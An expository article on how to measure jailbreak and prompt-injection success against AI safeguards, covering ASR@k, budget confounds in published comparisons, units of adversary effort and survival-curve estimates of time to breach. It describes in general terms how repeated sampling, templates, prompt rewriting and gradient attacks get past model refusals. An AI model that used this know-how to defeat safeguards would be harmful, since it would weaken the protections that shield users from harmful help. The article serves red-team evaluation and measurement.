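# Measuring attack success against AI safeguards as a function of adversary effort

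## What an attack success rate measures and what it leaves out

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. In AI, the attackers may be hired experts, contestants in a public competition or other AI models. Their target is usually a language model or an agent, which is a model that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. They try to get it to do something its developer wants it to refuse, such as explaining how to set up a phishing website or sending a user's passwords to a stranger. NIST, the US standards institute, considers competitions among human red teamers a key method of testing security because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to each target.

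Red teamers try to get past safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train a model to refuse, add classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and replies) and monitor accounts for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. A red-team result therefore applies to a model combined with a particular set of safeguards.

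A test starts from a list of attack goals, each a harmful request or task that the adversary wants the system to fulfil. An attempt is one try by the red teamer at a goal, and it ends in a response. A judge decides whether the response meets the stated criterion for success, and if it does, the attempt is a breach. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (such as checking that the reply lacks phrases like "I'm sorry") or another language model with written scoring instructions, and any of them can be wrong. The red teamer's method is the attack strategy, which much of the literature calls a "jailbreak" when its purpose is to get round a model's refusals. A single strategy may run to hundreds of attempts at the same goal.

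### A share of goals, within a budget

Red teams usually summarize a test in one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack goals they breached under a given procedure. If they breached 90 of 200 goals, the ASR is 45%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. If a team makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals and exactly one attempt per goal succeeds, the ASR is 100% even though only 1% of attempts worked.

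Some testers do report the share of attempts that succeed, which adds to the confusion. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition in which 464 red teamers made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and gives success rates over all attempts. Such a rate can be very low even for a model on which persistent attackers reached most of their goals, so it would be misleading to list it in the same table as an ASR.

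ASR@k is the share of attack goals that testers breached at least once within k attempts each. The definition has to include the number of attempts because one breach is enough for a goal to count. For the same reason, testers can stop work on a goal at its first breach without changing the result, and ASR@k never falls as k grows.

An ASR is hard to interpret without its k, just as a survival rate is hard to interpret without the number of years. The *International AI Safety Report* includes the k, putting the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half "when given 10 attempts". Many papers leave readers to work out k from the description of the experiment, and some use the same letter for something else. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a larger k means a stricter test of each attack prompt, which filters out prompts that worked once by luck. The ASR in that paper can therefore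 drop sharply between k = 1 and k = 10, while ASR@k as defined here can only hold steady or rise as k increases.

### What repetition does to a small chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Suppose that each attempt at some goal has the same probability p of being a breach, and that the attempts are independent of one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

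P(breach within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, a single attempt fails 99% of the time. But the adversary has a better than even chance of at least one breach in 69 attempts, and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) in 392.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

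The system is the same across each row, so a tester can make the system look safer by stopping early, and a researcher can make an attack look more effective by continuing.

The formula gives a rough sense of the size of the effect but is often a poor forecast. For example, VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. In prompt injection, an adversary plants instructions in material that an agent will read. In one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had that same independent chance, the rate would reach 98% within 20 attempts, but the reported rate was 78.6% after 200. Some goals are much harder than others, which an average p doesn't reflect.

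Repeating a request can still raise the measured success rate from zero to about half. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and by now old open-weight model from Meta, with no attack strategy. On one attempt each, their judges counted no breaches. They then repeated each request unchanged 100 times, at the software's default level of randomness. A judge model that looked for specific and convincing answers counted at least one breach for 50% of the requests, and a rule that only checked for missing refusal phrases did so for 100%. Some of the replies were incoherent, and the researchers' own informal reading put the share nearer 42%.

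### The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues built their argument around a published comparison of two attack strategies on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, which they proposed, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an established strategy. They concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

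The two numbers came from different procedures. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers sampled eight responses for each goal under each of 49 generation settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For the rival strategy, they ran 500 steps of optimisation for each goal and then generated a single response. The 0.89 is close to an ASR@392, while the 0.31 is an ASR@1. As the table above shows, a goal with a 1% chance per attempt would nearly always count as a success with 392 responses and almost never with one.

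The published comparison can be partly defended on grounds of effort, although it did not measure effort. An adversary who can easily draw 392 responses will do so, and 500 steps of optimisation also take work, so giving both strategies the same number of responses wouldn't equalise their effort either. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer match, in which the evaluator takes 392 of the 500 prompts that the rival strategy produced along the way, gets a response to each, and counts a goal as breached if any of them works.

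They also tested where the gain came from. Using the same 100 requests, they drew 49 responses per request under each generation setting and computed a single-attempt rate and a best-of-49 rate for each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the very highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. On the 7-billion-parameter version, however, the single-attempt rate also rose with temperature.

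The average success rate per attempt can stay flat or even fall while the best-of-49 rate climbs. For example, a higher temperature might raise one goal's chance of success per attempt from zero to 2% and lower another's from 50% to 40%. The average over single attempts falls, but over 49 attempts the first goal's chance of at least one success rises from zero to 63%, while the second goal remains almost certain to succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave others that had effectively no chance a slight one, which added up over repeated attempts.

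In their last experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether elaborate jailbreaks beat repeating the unmodified request. In a large published comparison, Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per goal, but had given the baseline, the unmodified request, only one. The baseline's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well, on the same 160 requests at a temperature of 2.0, its success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

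Incoherent replies of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues found may account for part of the 0.83, because a temperature of 2.0 is extreme and the judge was different from the one Chu and colleagues used. The model also dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how current models would fare. Even so, a high ASR@50 can't be credited to a strategy without knowing what 50 plain requests achieve. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting two baselines, one with the unchanged request asked once and one with it asked as many times as the attack was allowed to try.

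### Estimates, and what they are estimates of

The case study relies on the statistical distinction between an estimate and an estimand. An estimate is the number calculated from the data at hand. The estimand is the quantity being estimated, a fact about a wider population that nobody observes directly. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with an invented clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the people in the trial, but they matter to a doctor only as evidence about the three-year survival rate among future patients.

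The figures 0.89 and 0.31 aren't comparable because they estimate different quantities. The first estimates the probability that at least one of 392 responses to a harmful request is a breach, and the second estimates the probability that a single response is. Correct confidence intervals around the two figures wouldn't make them comparable. Neither would a larger sample, which brings each estimate closer to its own estimand. A clinical trial would have the same problem if it reported two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, even if it enrolled ten times as many patients.

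From this the paper derives two conditions that, if both hold, make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the quantities behind the rates. This requires stating what counts as success, what population of harmful requests the goals represent, and what the adversary knows and what resources it has. It also requires stating the rule for turning many attempts into one verdict per goal, which depends on k.

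An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on that rule. On Vicuna, another small open-weight model, a strategy of rewriting the request led one based on fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%, but the rewriting strategy had generated up to 25 responses per goal and the other only one. When the researchers allowed both at most five, the fictional scenarios led by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the rewriting strategy from five separate searches to one, so the budget alone may not explain the whole reversal. Still, without the procedure, the two pairs of numbers would lead readers to opposite conclusions about which attack was stronger.

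The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must be a sound measurement of the quantity it stands for. A judge that errs more often on one system's replies than on another's can create a difference where none exists. A poor list of goals can do the same. The 160 requests of Chu and colleagues included questions about how to use adult dating apps, which hardly any policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with the usage policy they supposedly violated, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly fine. A high ASR on such a list mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions.

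Conceptual coherence is, in principle, the easier of the two to achieve. Researchers need to set the budget before the test and state it in the write-up. In practice, the study found that papers often define their ASR ambiguously and omit the code that computes it. Readers can seldom correct for this because they would need a record of individual attempts, which few teams publish.

### When a single rate is enough

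A single attack success rate is still useful because it is easy to explain, fits in a table and takes relatively few attempts to measure. An ASR@1 over 200 goals takes 200 attempts, while an ASR@100 can take 20,000, and a person or an automated grader has to judge the response to each one.

A single attack success rate is enough for some purposes. Much red teaming serves as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", meaning that it finds examples of bad behaviour the developer didn't know about. After one confirmed breach, the developer can start on a fix without knowing how many attempts the flaw usually takes to exploit. A single rate is also enough when the setting actually limits an adversary to k attempts, because ASR@k is then the quantity of interest. Finally, some attacks have a fixed number of prompts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested strategies that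 consist of a fixed list of prompts, with the randomness in the model's replies turned off. Once all eight prompts on a list have been tried, repeating them can't change the result, so the rate at eight attempts is also the rate at any larger number.

A developer can also rerun the same test after every change to the system and look closer if the success rate rises. A fall in the rate is weaker evidence, because the attacks were designed for the old version. NIST describes how an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor did. When testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the measured success rate increased dramatically.

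A single attack success rate doesn't measure how hard a system is to breach. Agreeing on a common budget helps, but the result then depends on the budget chosen. He et al. ran 11 attack strategies against the same models with the same limit on the number of responses. On Llama 3.1-8B, one strategy led another by 60.5% to 43.5% after five attempts per goal, but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100.

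A third strategy also finished at 96.0%, so it would tie with the eventual leader on ASR@100. But it needed fewer attempts, averaging 17.9 per goal against the leader's 27.4. Those averages count each unbreached goal as 100 attempts. Without the unbreached goals, the averages are about 14 and 24.

In a hypothetical example, red teamers test two systems on the same 100 goals, with up to ten attempts at each goal. They achieve the same 60 goals on both systems, always on the first attempt against System A and always on the tenth against System B.

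| | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | Attempts per breached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| System B | 0% | 0% | 60% | 10 |

Both systems have an ASR@10 of 60%, but a breach of System B takes ten times as many attempts. If both developers start suspending accounts after five failed attempts, an adversary with one account per goal still gets all 60 breaches on System A but none on System B.

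## How to measure an adversary's effort

Breaching System B took ten times as many attempts as breaching System A, but that means ten times the work only if each attempt takes about the same effort. Attempts vary a lot. An adversary may paste in a request copied from a forum, or spend an hour of computing time on the wording of a single prompt. Plotting success against effort therefore requires choosing a unit of effort, and the choice can change which of two attacks appears to take less.

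Security engineers call the computational effort needed to break a system its work factor. Anyone can break a cipher in principle by trying every key, so cryptographers estimate how many operations the search would take and compare that with how many a realistic adversary could perform. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026). They argue that a developer doesn't need perfect robustness, as long as attacks take enough effort to deter realistic adversaries.

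The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because the work factor of a widely used cipher is based on the best attack found in years of public study, while a red team measures only the effort required by the attacks it happened to try. The red team's figure is therefore an upper limit on the effort required by the easiest attack.

### Candidate units

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Adversary it fits |
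|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Exposure to rate limits, monitoring and bans | Work done before each attempt | An outsider using a commercial service |
| Conversation turns | Exposure during long exchanges | Work done outside the conversation | Someone typing into a chat window |
| Strategies | The number of distinct ideas tried | The time each idea takes to find and apply | A skilled team facing an unfamiliar safeguard |
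| Tokens | The text that models read and write | Model size, prices and human work | An AI agent that works for hours |
| Computing operations | The work of all the models involved | Human ideas, bans and prices | A group running open-weight models on its own hardware |
| Dollars | Everything the adversary has to buy | Unpaid work, and changes in price | A criminal business |
| Expert hours | Human persistence | Differences in skill, and computer time | A small team of specialists |

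He and colleagues argue for measuring effort by the number of calls to the target model. This equals the number of attempts when each attempt is a single message. Every attack requires calls, an evaluator can count them even on a closed commercial system, and providers respond to suspicious calls with warnings and suspensions. Under the paper's rules, refused and blocked requests count as calls, and a batch of ten responses counts as ten calls.

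An adversary can make fewer calls to the target by doing more work before each one, so He and colleagues separately counted calls to the adversary's own attacking model. One strategy, allowed at most 20 target calls per goal, called its attacking model nearly 50 times per goal on average. No existing strategy that used an attacking model was efficient in both kinds of call, so the researchers designed one that averaged about seven of each.

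An adversary who works towards a goal over many messages uses more turns than attempts. A ten-message conversation that the judge scores once is one attempt, but the provider's monitoring could detect it at any of the ten messages. Counting distinct strategies makes most sense against a safeguard that blocks some methods almost completely and others hardly at all, because repeating a blocked method adds effort with little chance of success.

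The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to measure the effort of AI agents that attack simulated company networks. In one test, AISI plotted the average number of attack steps completed, out of 32, against total tokens spent, up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of its ten runs. Tokens are easy to log, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model and usually costs more.

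Expert hours are the obvious unit when people invent the attacks, and some developers and government institutes report their results that way. But an hour of a novice's work is not the same amount of effort as an hour of a specialist's, and AI attackers also differ in skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) compares more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models by their capability gap, because familiar methods may stop working once the target is more capable than the attacker. A report that measures effort in hours or attempts should therefore state who, or which model, was attacking.

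Running time is a poor measure of effort for automated attacks because it depends on the hardware. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared several attacks in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, including one that normally stops after a minute. With that time limit, a faster computer would have made the attack stronger, so they removed the limit and counted computing operations for every attack.

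### The risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues also count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a model performs. A model with N parameters needs roughly 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 trillion FLOPs (1.6 TFLOPs) to process 100 tokens.

They add up these costs for each attempt. The cheapest of their three attacks puts the request into a ready-made template. Its cost is that of generating the target's reply plus that of running the judge:

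cost per template attempt = 2 × N(target) × L(reply) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input)

The second attack adds a model that rewrites the prompt after each failure, so running that model adds to the attacker's effort. The third is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the optimisation strategy from the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31. For each attempt, it runs 128 variants of the prompt through the target and does a calculation that the researchers count as three more runs.

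With typical lengths from the paper, a template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 36 TFLOPs, of which 4 are for a 250-token reply and 32 are for the judge, which is the same size and reads about 2,000 tokens. A gradient-based attempt takes another 210 TFLOPs (131 × 1.6), for a total of 246, or about seven times as much compute as a template attempt.

Most of the cost of a template attempt comes from the judge. Many adversaries wouldn't need one, because they could read the reply themselves. Without the judge, the cost ratio between the two attacks would rise from about seven to more than fifty.

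The published totals are also smaller than the formula implies. On one model, the researchers report that templates reach a 50% success rate with 9.2 TFLOPs, but by the formula a single attempt should take about 36. The total for the gradient-based attack is too low by nearly the same factor, so ratios between attacks are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

The researchers then plot a curve with one point for each attempt budget from one to ten. The vertical axis shows the share of goals breached within that budget, which they call risk and which is the same as ASR@k. The horizontal axis shows the average computation used per goal up to that point, with work on a goal stopping at its first breach. Some goals take more computation than this average, so it shouldn't be read as a limit. If half the goals are breached on the first attempt and the rest aren't breached in ten, the curve ends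 at 5.5 attempts' worth of computation, even though each goal took either one attempt or ten.

One of the two summaries they then take from the curve is compute to 50% risk, the average computation at which the attack has breached half the goals. If the attack never does, they record the value as infinite, which means only that the required computation exceeds the tested budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used a similar measure, with straight lines between the tested points to estimate where an attack reached a chosen success rate. Computation is easy to miscount. In that study, a software bug undercounted the operations for an 11.6-billion-parameter model, and the researchers had to correct the figure by hand.

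The other summary is average efficiency. Ehghaghi and colleagues define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation, which is the curve's average height, a unitless number between 0 and 1. Their tables, however, list it in risk per TFLOP, with values close to the final success rate divided by the computation spent. For one model, 0.52 divided by 521 TFLOPs is about 0.001, which matches the table, whereas the curve's average height would be hundreds of times larger. Anyone reusing the measure should check which version they have.

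### What the success rate hides

The study covers ten open-weight models from three families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran the three attacks on the 200 goals of HarmBench and the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, two public lists of harmful requests. They allowed up to ten attempts per goal and repeated each test with ten random seeds, the starting values for the random choices.

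The table below shows some of the HarmBench results. The Tulu3 rows show successive training stages of the same 8-billion-parameter model. SFT trains the base model to imitate example answers, DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and RLVR rewards answers that a program can check.

| Model | Gradient-based: ASR@10 | Gradient-based: TFLOPs to 50% | Templates: ASR@10 | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% |
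|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 base | 100% | 59 | 100% | 9 |
| Tulu3-SFT | 31% | not reached | 50% | 52 |
| Tulu3-DPO | 52% | 521 | 67% | 41 |
| Tulu3-RLVR | 54% | 504 | 90% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |

On Tulu3-DPO, templates had a somewhat higher success rate than the gradient-based attack (67% versus 52%), but needed only about one-thirteenth of the computation. On the base model, both attacks breached every goal, so their ASR@10 was the same, yet the gradient-based attack took more than six times as much computation to reach 50%.

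The Qwen2.5 models differ mainly in size. From the smallest to the largest, the effort needed to reach 50% attack success rises 20-fold for the gradient-based attack but only 2.8-fold for template attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against high-effort attacks but poorly against low-effort ones.

That contrast depends partly on counting the judge's compute as adversary effort, because the judge stays the same size while the target grows. With the paper's typical lengths, a gradient-based attempt takes about five times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but a template attempt takes only about 10% more, because the judge uses most of it. The number of attempts needed must then have risen about fourfold for the gradient-based attack and two-and-a-half-fold for templates. If the adversary read the replies personally instead of using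 a judge, each attempt would take 14 times as much compute on the largest model under either attack, and the total rise would be closer to 60-fold for the gradient-based attack and 35-fold for templates. By this rough recalculation, size still helps more against the gradient-based attack, but the difference is much smaller than in the published figures.

The curves for two models can also cross. The researchers found that, under the attack that rewrites prompts, Qwen3-4B was harder to breach than a version with extra safety training at low budgets, but easier at higher budgets. The computation needed for a breach also varied by type of harm. With templates, reaching 50% success on the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

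The models ranked almost the same on both lists of goals, although the lists share some requests. The limit of ten attempts is a more serious weakness. The same gradient-based strategy had run for 500 steps in the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31, so "not reached" in the table mostly means that the attack ended early.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack by the compute they used, measured in FLOPs: optimisation, repeated rewriting by a model, selection among many samples, and genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts. They fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling, to each set of results. The fit gives separate estimates of how quickly an attack improves and where it levels off.

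Attacks that rewrite prompts tended to gain more per operation than attacks based on optimisation. To test why, Wang and colleagues started both kinds of attack from the same state, and the rewriting attacks made better progress. They also found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harms.

Boreiko and colleagues, who also counted operations, found the opposite ranking. Their best attack was a random search over wording, with an average ASR of 89% across ten models. An attack that used a language model to rewrite prompts averaged 13%. But the random search starts from a hand-written template, and the count excludes the effort of writing it. The ranking of two families of attack can therefore depend on which attack represents each family and how much human work went into each attack beforehand.

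### Two attempts at a single number

A curve of success against effort is awkward to put in a table, so some researchers combine the two into one number. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected cost per breach, which is the average effort per goal divided by the attack success rate (ASR). This equals the total effort on all goals, including those never breached, divided by the number of goals breached. A goal that is never breached counts as using the full effort budget.

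If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, an evaluator could recover the whole curve of ASR against number of attempts from a single number, the average number of attempts per goal divided by the ASR. With a limit of k attempts, the average would be (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p and the ASR would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the ratio would be 1/p whatever the limit.

When goals differ in difficulty, the average number of attempts per breach depends on when the testers stop. Testers breached System A on the first attempt for 60 goals and failed in all ten attempts on each of the other 40. They therefore made 460 attempts for 60 breaches, or 7.7 per breach. The figure would have been 4.3 with a limit of five attempts per goal, and 67.7 with a limit of 100 if the other 40 goals had still produced no breaches.

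Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B to reason about a user's intentions before replying, and tested it with an automated attack that made up to ten attempts per goal. With this training, the average number of attempts per goal rose from 3.5 to 8.0 and the ASR@10 fell from 90.8% to 38.3%, so the number of attempts per breach rose from 3.9 to 20.9. The table compares the measured success rates with those expected if each attempt had a constant 1 in 3.9 or 1 in 20.9 chance of succeeding.

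| | ASR@3 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, measured | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Original model, implied by cost per breach | 59% | 78% | 95% |
| Trained model, measured | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% |
| Trained model, implied by cost per breach | 14% | 22% | 39% |

The single number reproduces the trained model's curve well. For the original model, the success it predicts is too low at three attempts and too high at ten, as one would expect if some goals were much easier than others. One needs the curve to tell whether the single number fits a given model.

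Cost per breach is also unstable when breaches are rare. The same training raised it 122-fold against one multi-turn attack, the largest gain in the study. The attack's success rates, 86.7% before training and 1.7% after, correspond to 104 and two breaches on 120 goals. At the same average effort, three breaches after training would have made the increase about 81-fold, one would have made it about 244-fold, and none would have made the cost infinite.

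Miah and colleagues counted effort in turns for some attacks and in independent attempts, search iterations or reformulations for others. Because the units differ, readers can't compare or average the amount of effort across these attacks. The multiple for a single attack has no unit and is still meaningful.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, start from the ASR and subtract a penalty for effort. They reason that each call to the target is another opportunity for the provider to notice the attack. A goal without a breach scores zero, and a goal with one scores

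1 − c(K/N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the most that could have occurred, and c sets the size of the penalty. The final score is the average over all goals. Menon and Cheng set c at 0.2, so a breach on the last possible call counts as 0.8 of a breach. They don't derive this value from a detection rate or a price.

The choice of c decides which attack ranks higher in one of their comparisons. On Mistral-7B, an attack that rewrites its prompt up to 20 times had an ASR of 31%, and a single-attempt attack had 25%. After the discount, the rewriting attack scored 24.8%, just behind the single-attempt attack. With c at 0.19, it would have scored 25.1% and stayed ahead. On Vicuna-7B, the rewriting attack had an ASR of 17% before the discount and the single-attempt attack had 16.2%, so any c above about 0.05 reverses their order.

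The discount also added no information about the rewriting attack. The attack's score was exactly 0.8 times its ASR on all three models tested, so every breach received the maximum penalty. Menon and Cheng explain that this attack used its full 20 iterations each time. Early and late successes therefore counted the same, which is the defect the score was meant to fix.

Another weakness is that the penalty depends on the call limit as well as the number of calls. The penalty for twenty extra calls is 0.2 of a breach when the limit is 20, but only about 0.001 when the limit is 250, which was the limit for the gradient-based attack in the same study. An evaluator can therefore make an attack look more efficient by raising the limit, even if the attack doesn't use the extra calls.

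Even with an agreed limit and c, different curves can produce the same score. System B, where the attacker achieved 60 goals on the tenth of ten attempts, would score 48%, the same as a system where the attacker achieved 48 goals on the first attempt and no others. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the discounted score next to the ordinary ASR. This would distinguish these systems, but the two numbers still don't show how many goals an attacker achieves within five attempts.

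### Human insight, bans and falling prices

One objection to measuring effort in computation is that successful attacks often depend on an idea. A template takes almost no computation to use, however long someone spent writing it. He et al. acknowledge the same gap in their count of target calls. No conversion rate between operations and ideas would fix this, but an evaluator can separately report the expert hours spent finding a strategy that works and the attempts or operations needed to apply it to each further goal. Later adversaries may need only the attempts or operations, because they can reuse a known jailbreak. A risk-compute curve for a published attack is therefore a reasonable estimate of their effort, but it underestimates the effort of inventing a new attack.

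Account bans are a stronger objection. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their models on their own hardware, where there are no accounts to suspend. In one attack, they optimised prompts on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and then used them on an 8-billion-parameter one, where they succeeded on 15% of the HarmBench goals. The provider of the larger model can't observe most of the computation in such an attack. Evaluators testing a commercial service should therefore count calls to the target even when computation is their main unit. They may not be able to calculate FLOPs anyway, since developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts.

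An evaluator who knows how often monitoring catches an attack can include the effect of bans directly in the calculation. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of ending in a suspension. An adversary with one account then has a 38% chance (0.95^19) of still being active for a twentieth attempt. Unlike c, the suspension rate can be measured by a provider. An adversary who can open more accounts instead faces a cost per account, which is easiest to express in dollars.

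Dollars are also the unit that people outside the field understand best, and cost remains informative after the success rate reaches its maximum. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, working as agents with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the UK institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Their success rates are therefore identical, but a measure of effort, such as the price of a run, could still show which model is cheaper to use.

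Prices for AI work change quickly, so a cost in dollars should be reported with its date. Open-weight models have matched older closed models in AISI's cybersecurity tests and are much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Counting computing operations instead of dollars doesn't fully solve the problem, because a newer and smaller model may do the same work with fewer operations. The practical solution is to log the attempts, tokens, models and any hours of human work used for each goal, and calculate the dollar cost from that record. If prices change, an evaluator can then redraw the curve of attack success against cost without repeating the test.

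## Estimating a time-to-breach curve from red-team attempts

A log of attempts alone is enough to plot attack success against effort, but goals that testers never breached need special handling. If a team gave up on a goal after 30 attempts, we know only that a breach would have taken more than 30. Leaving such goals out makes the system look weaker than it is, and treating them as unbreachable makes it look stronger. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and its methods apply to attack goals with little change.

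### Survival, hazard and censoring

The time to breach, T, is the effort spent on a goal up to and including its first breach. Its unit can be hours, dollars or computing operations, but the arithmetic is easiest when the unit is attempts.

The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that no breach occurs within t attempts. The time-to-breach curve is 1 − S(t), the share of goals breached within t attempts. If every goal gets at least t attempts, its value at t is ASR@t.

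The hazard h(t) is the probability of a breach at attempt t, given none so far:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t) = (S(t − 1) − S(t)) / S(t − 1)

Suppose that 80 of 100 goals remain unbreached after four attempts, and that the fifth attempt breaches eight of them. The hazard at attempt 5 is 8/80, or 10%, and survival falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Survival can also be calculated from the hazards, because a goal that survives t attempts must survive each of them in turn:

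S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the hazard is always p and the probability that the safeguard survives t attempts is (1 − p)^t, as in the earlier formula for repeated attempts.

Statisticians call an observation right-censored when the test ended before the event, so that the true time is known only to be later than the last observation. A red-team goal is right-censored if the attempt budget runs out, the session ends or the provider closes the account before a breach. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that the standard methods assume censoring carries no information about what would have happened next. Testers violate this assumption if they abandon the goals that look hopeless.

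### A Kaplan–Meier curve by hand

The standard way to estimate a survival curve from censored data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each attempt, the evaluator estimates the hazard by dividing the number of breaches by the number of goals still under test. One minus the hazard is the chance of surviving that attempt, and multiplying these chances for all attempts up to a given point gives the height of the curve there.

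In a hypothetical test, a red team can make up to ten attempts at each of eight goals. It breaches four goals, at attempts 1, 2, 4 and 6. Two others remain unbreached after all ten attempts. A power cut ends the sessions for the remaining two before either is breached, one after attempt 3 and the other after attempt 5.

| Attempt | Goals under test (n) | Breaches (d) | Hazard (d/n) | Survival after the attempt |
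|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1/7 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.400 |
| 7 to 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |

Before attempt 4, two of the eight goals have been breached and one has dropped out, so five remain under test. A breach at attempt 4 multiplies survival by 4/5, from 0.75 to 0.60. The goal that dropped out after attempt 3 counts in the first three rows, because the team made three attempts at it, but not in later rows.

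An estimated 60% of such goals would be breached within ten attempts. The median time to breach is six attempts, because survival first reaches 0.5 or lower at the sixth attempt.

Eight goals are very few, and Greenwood's formula shows how uncertain the estimate is. The standard error of the survival estimate is

SE = S(t) × √( sum of d / (n(n − d)) )

where the sum runs over every attempt up to t. Only attempts with a breach contribute, and here they contribute 1/56, 1/42, 1/20 and 1/6. These add up to 0.258, whose square root is 0.508. Multiplying by the survival estimate of 0.4 gives a standard error of 0.203. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.00 to 0.80, so the share breached within ten attempts could be anywhere from 20% to nearly all of them.

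A symmetric interval of this kind can also include impossible values, such as the upper limit of 1.05 for survival after attempt 2. Many statistics packages therefore calculate the interval for log(−log S) and convert the limits back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. In this example, that interval runs from 0.07 to 0.73 at attempt 10.

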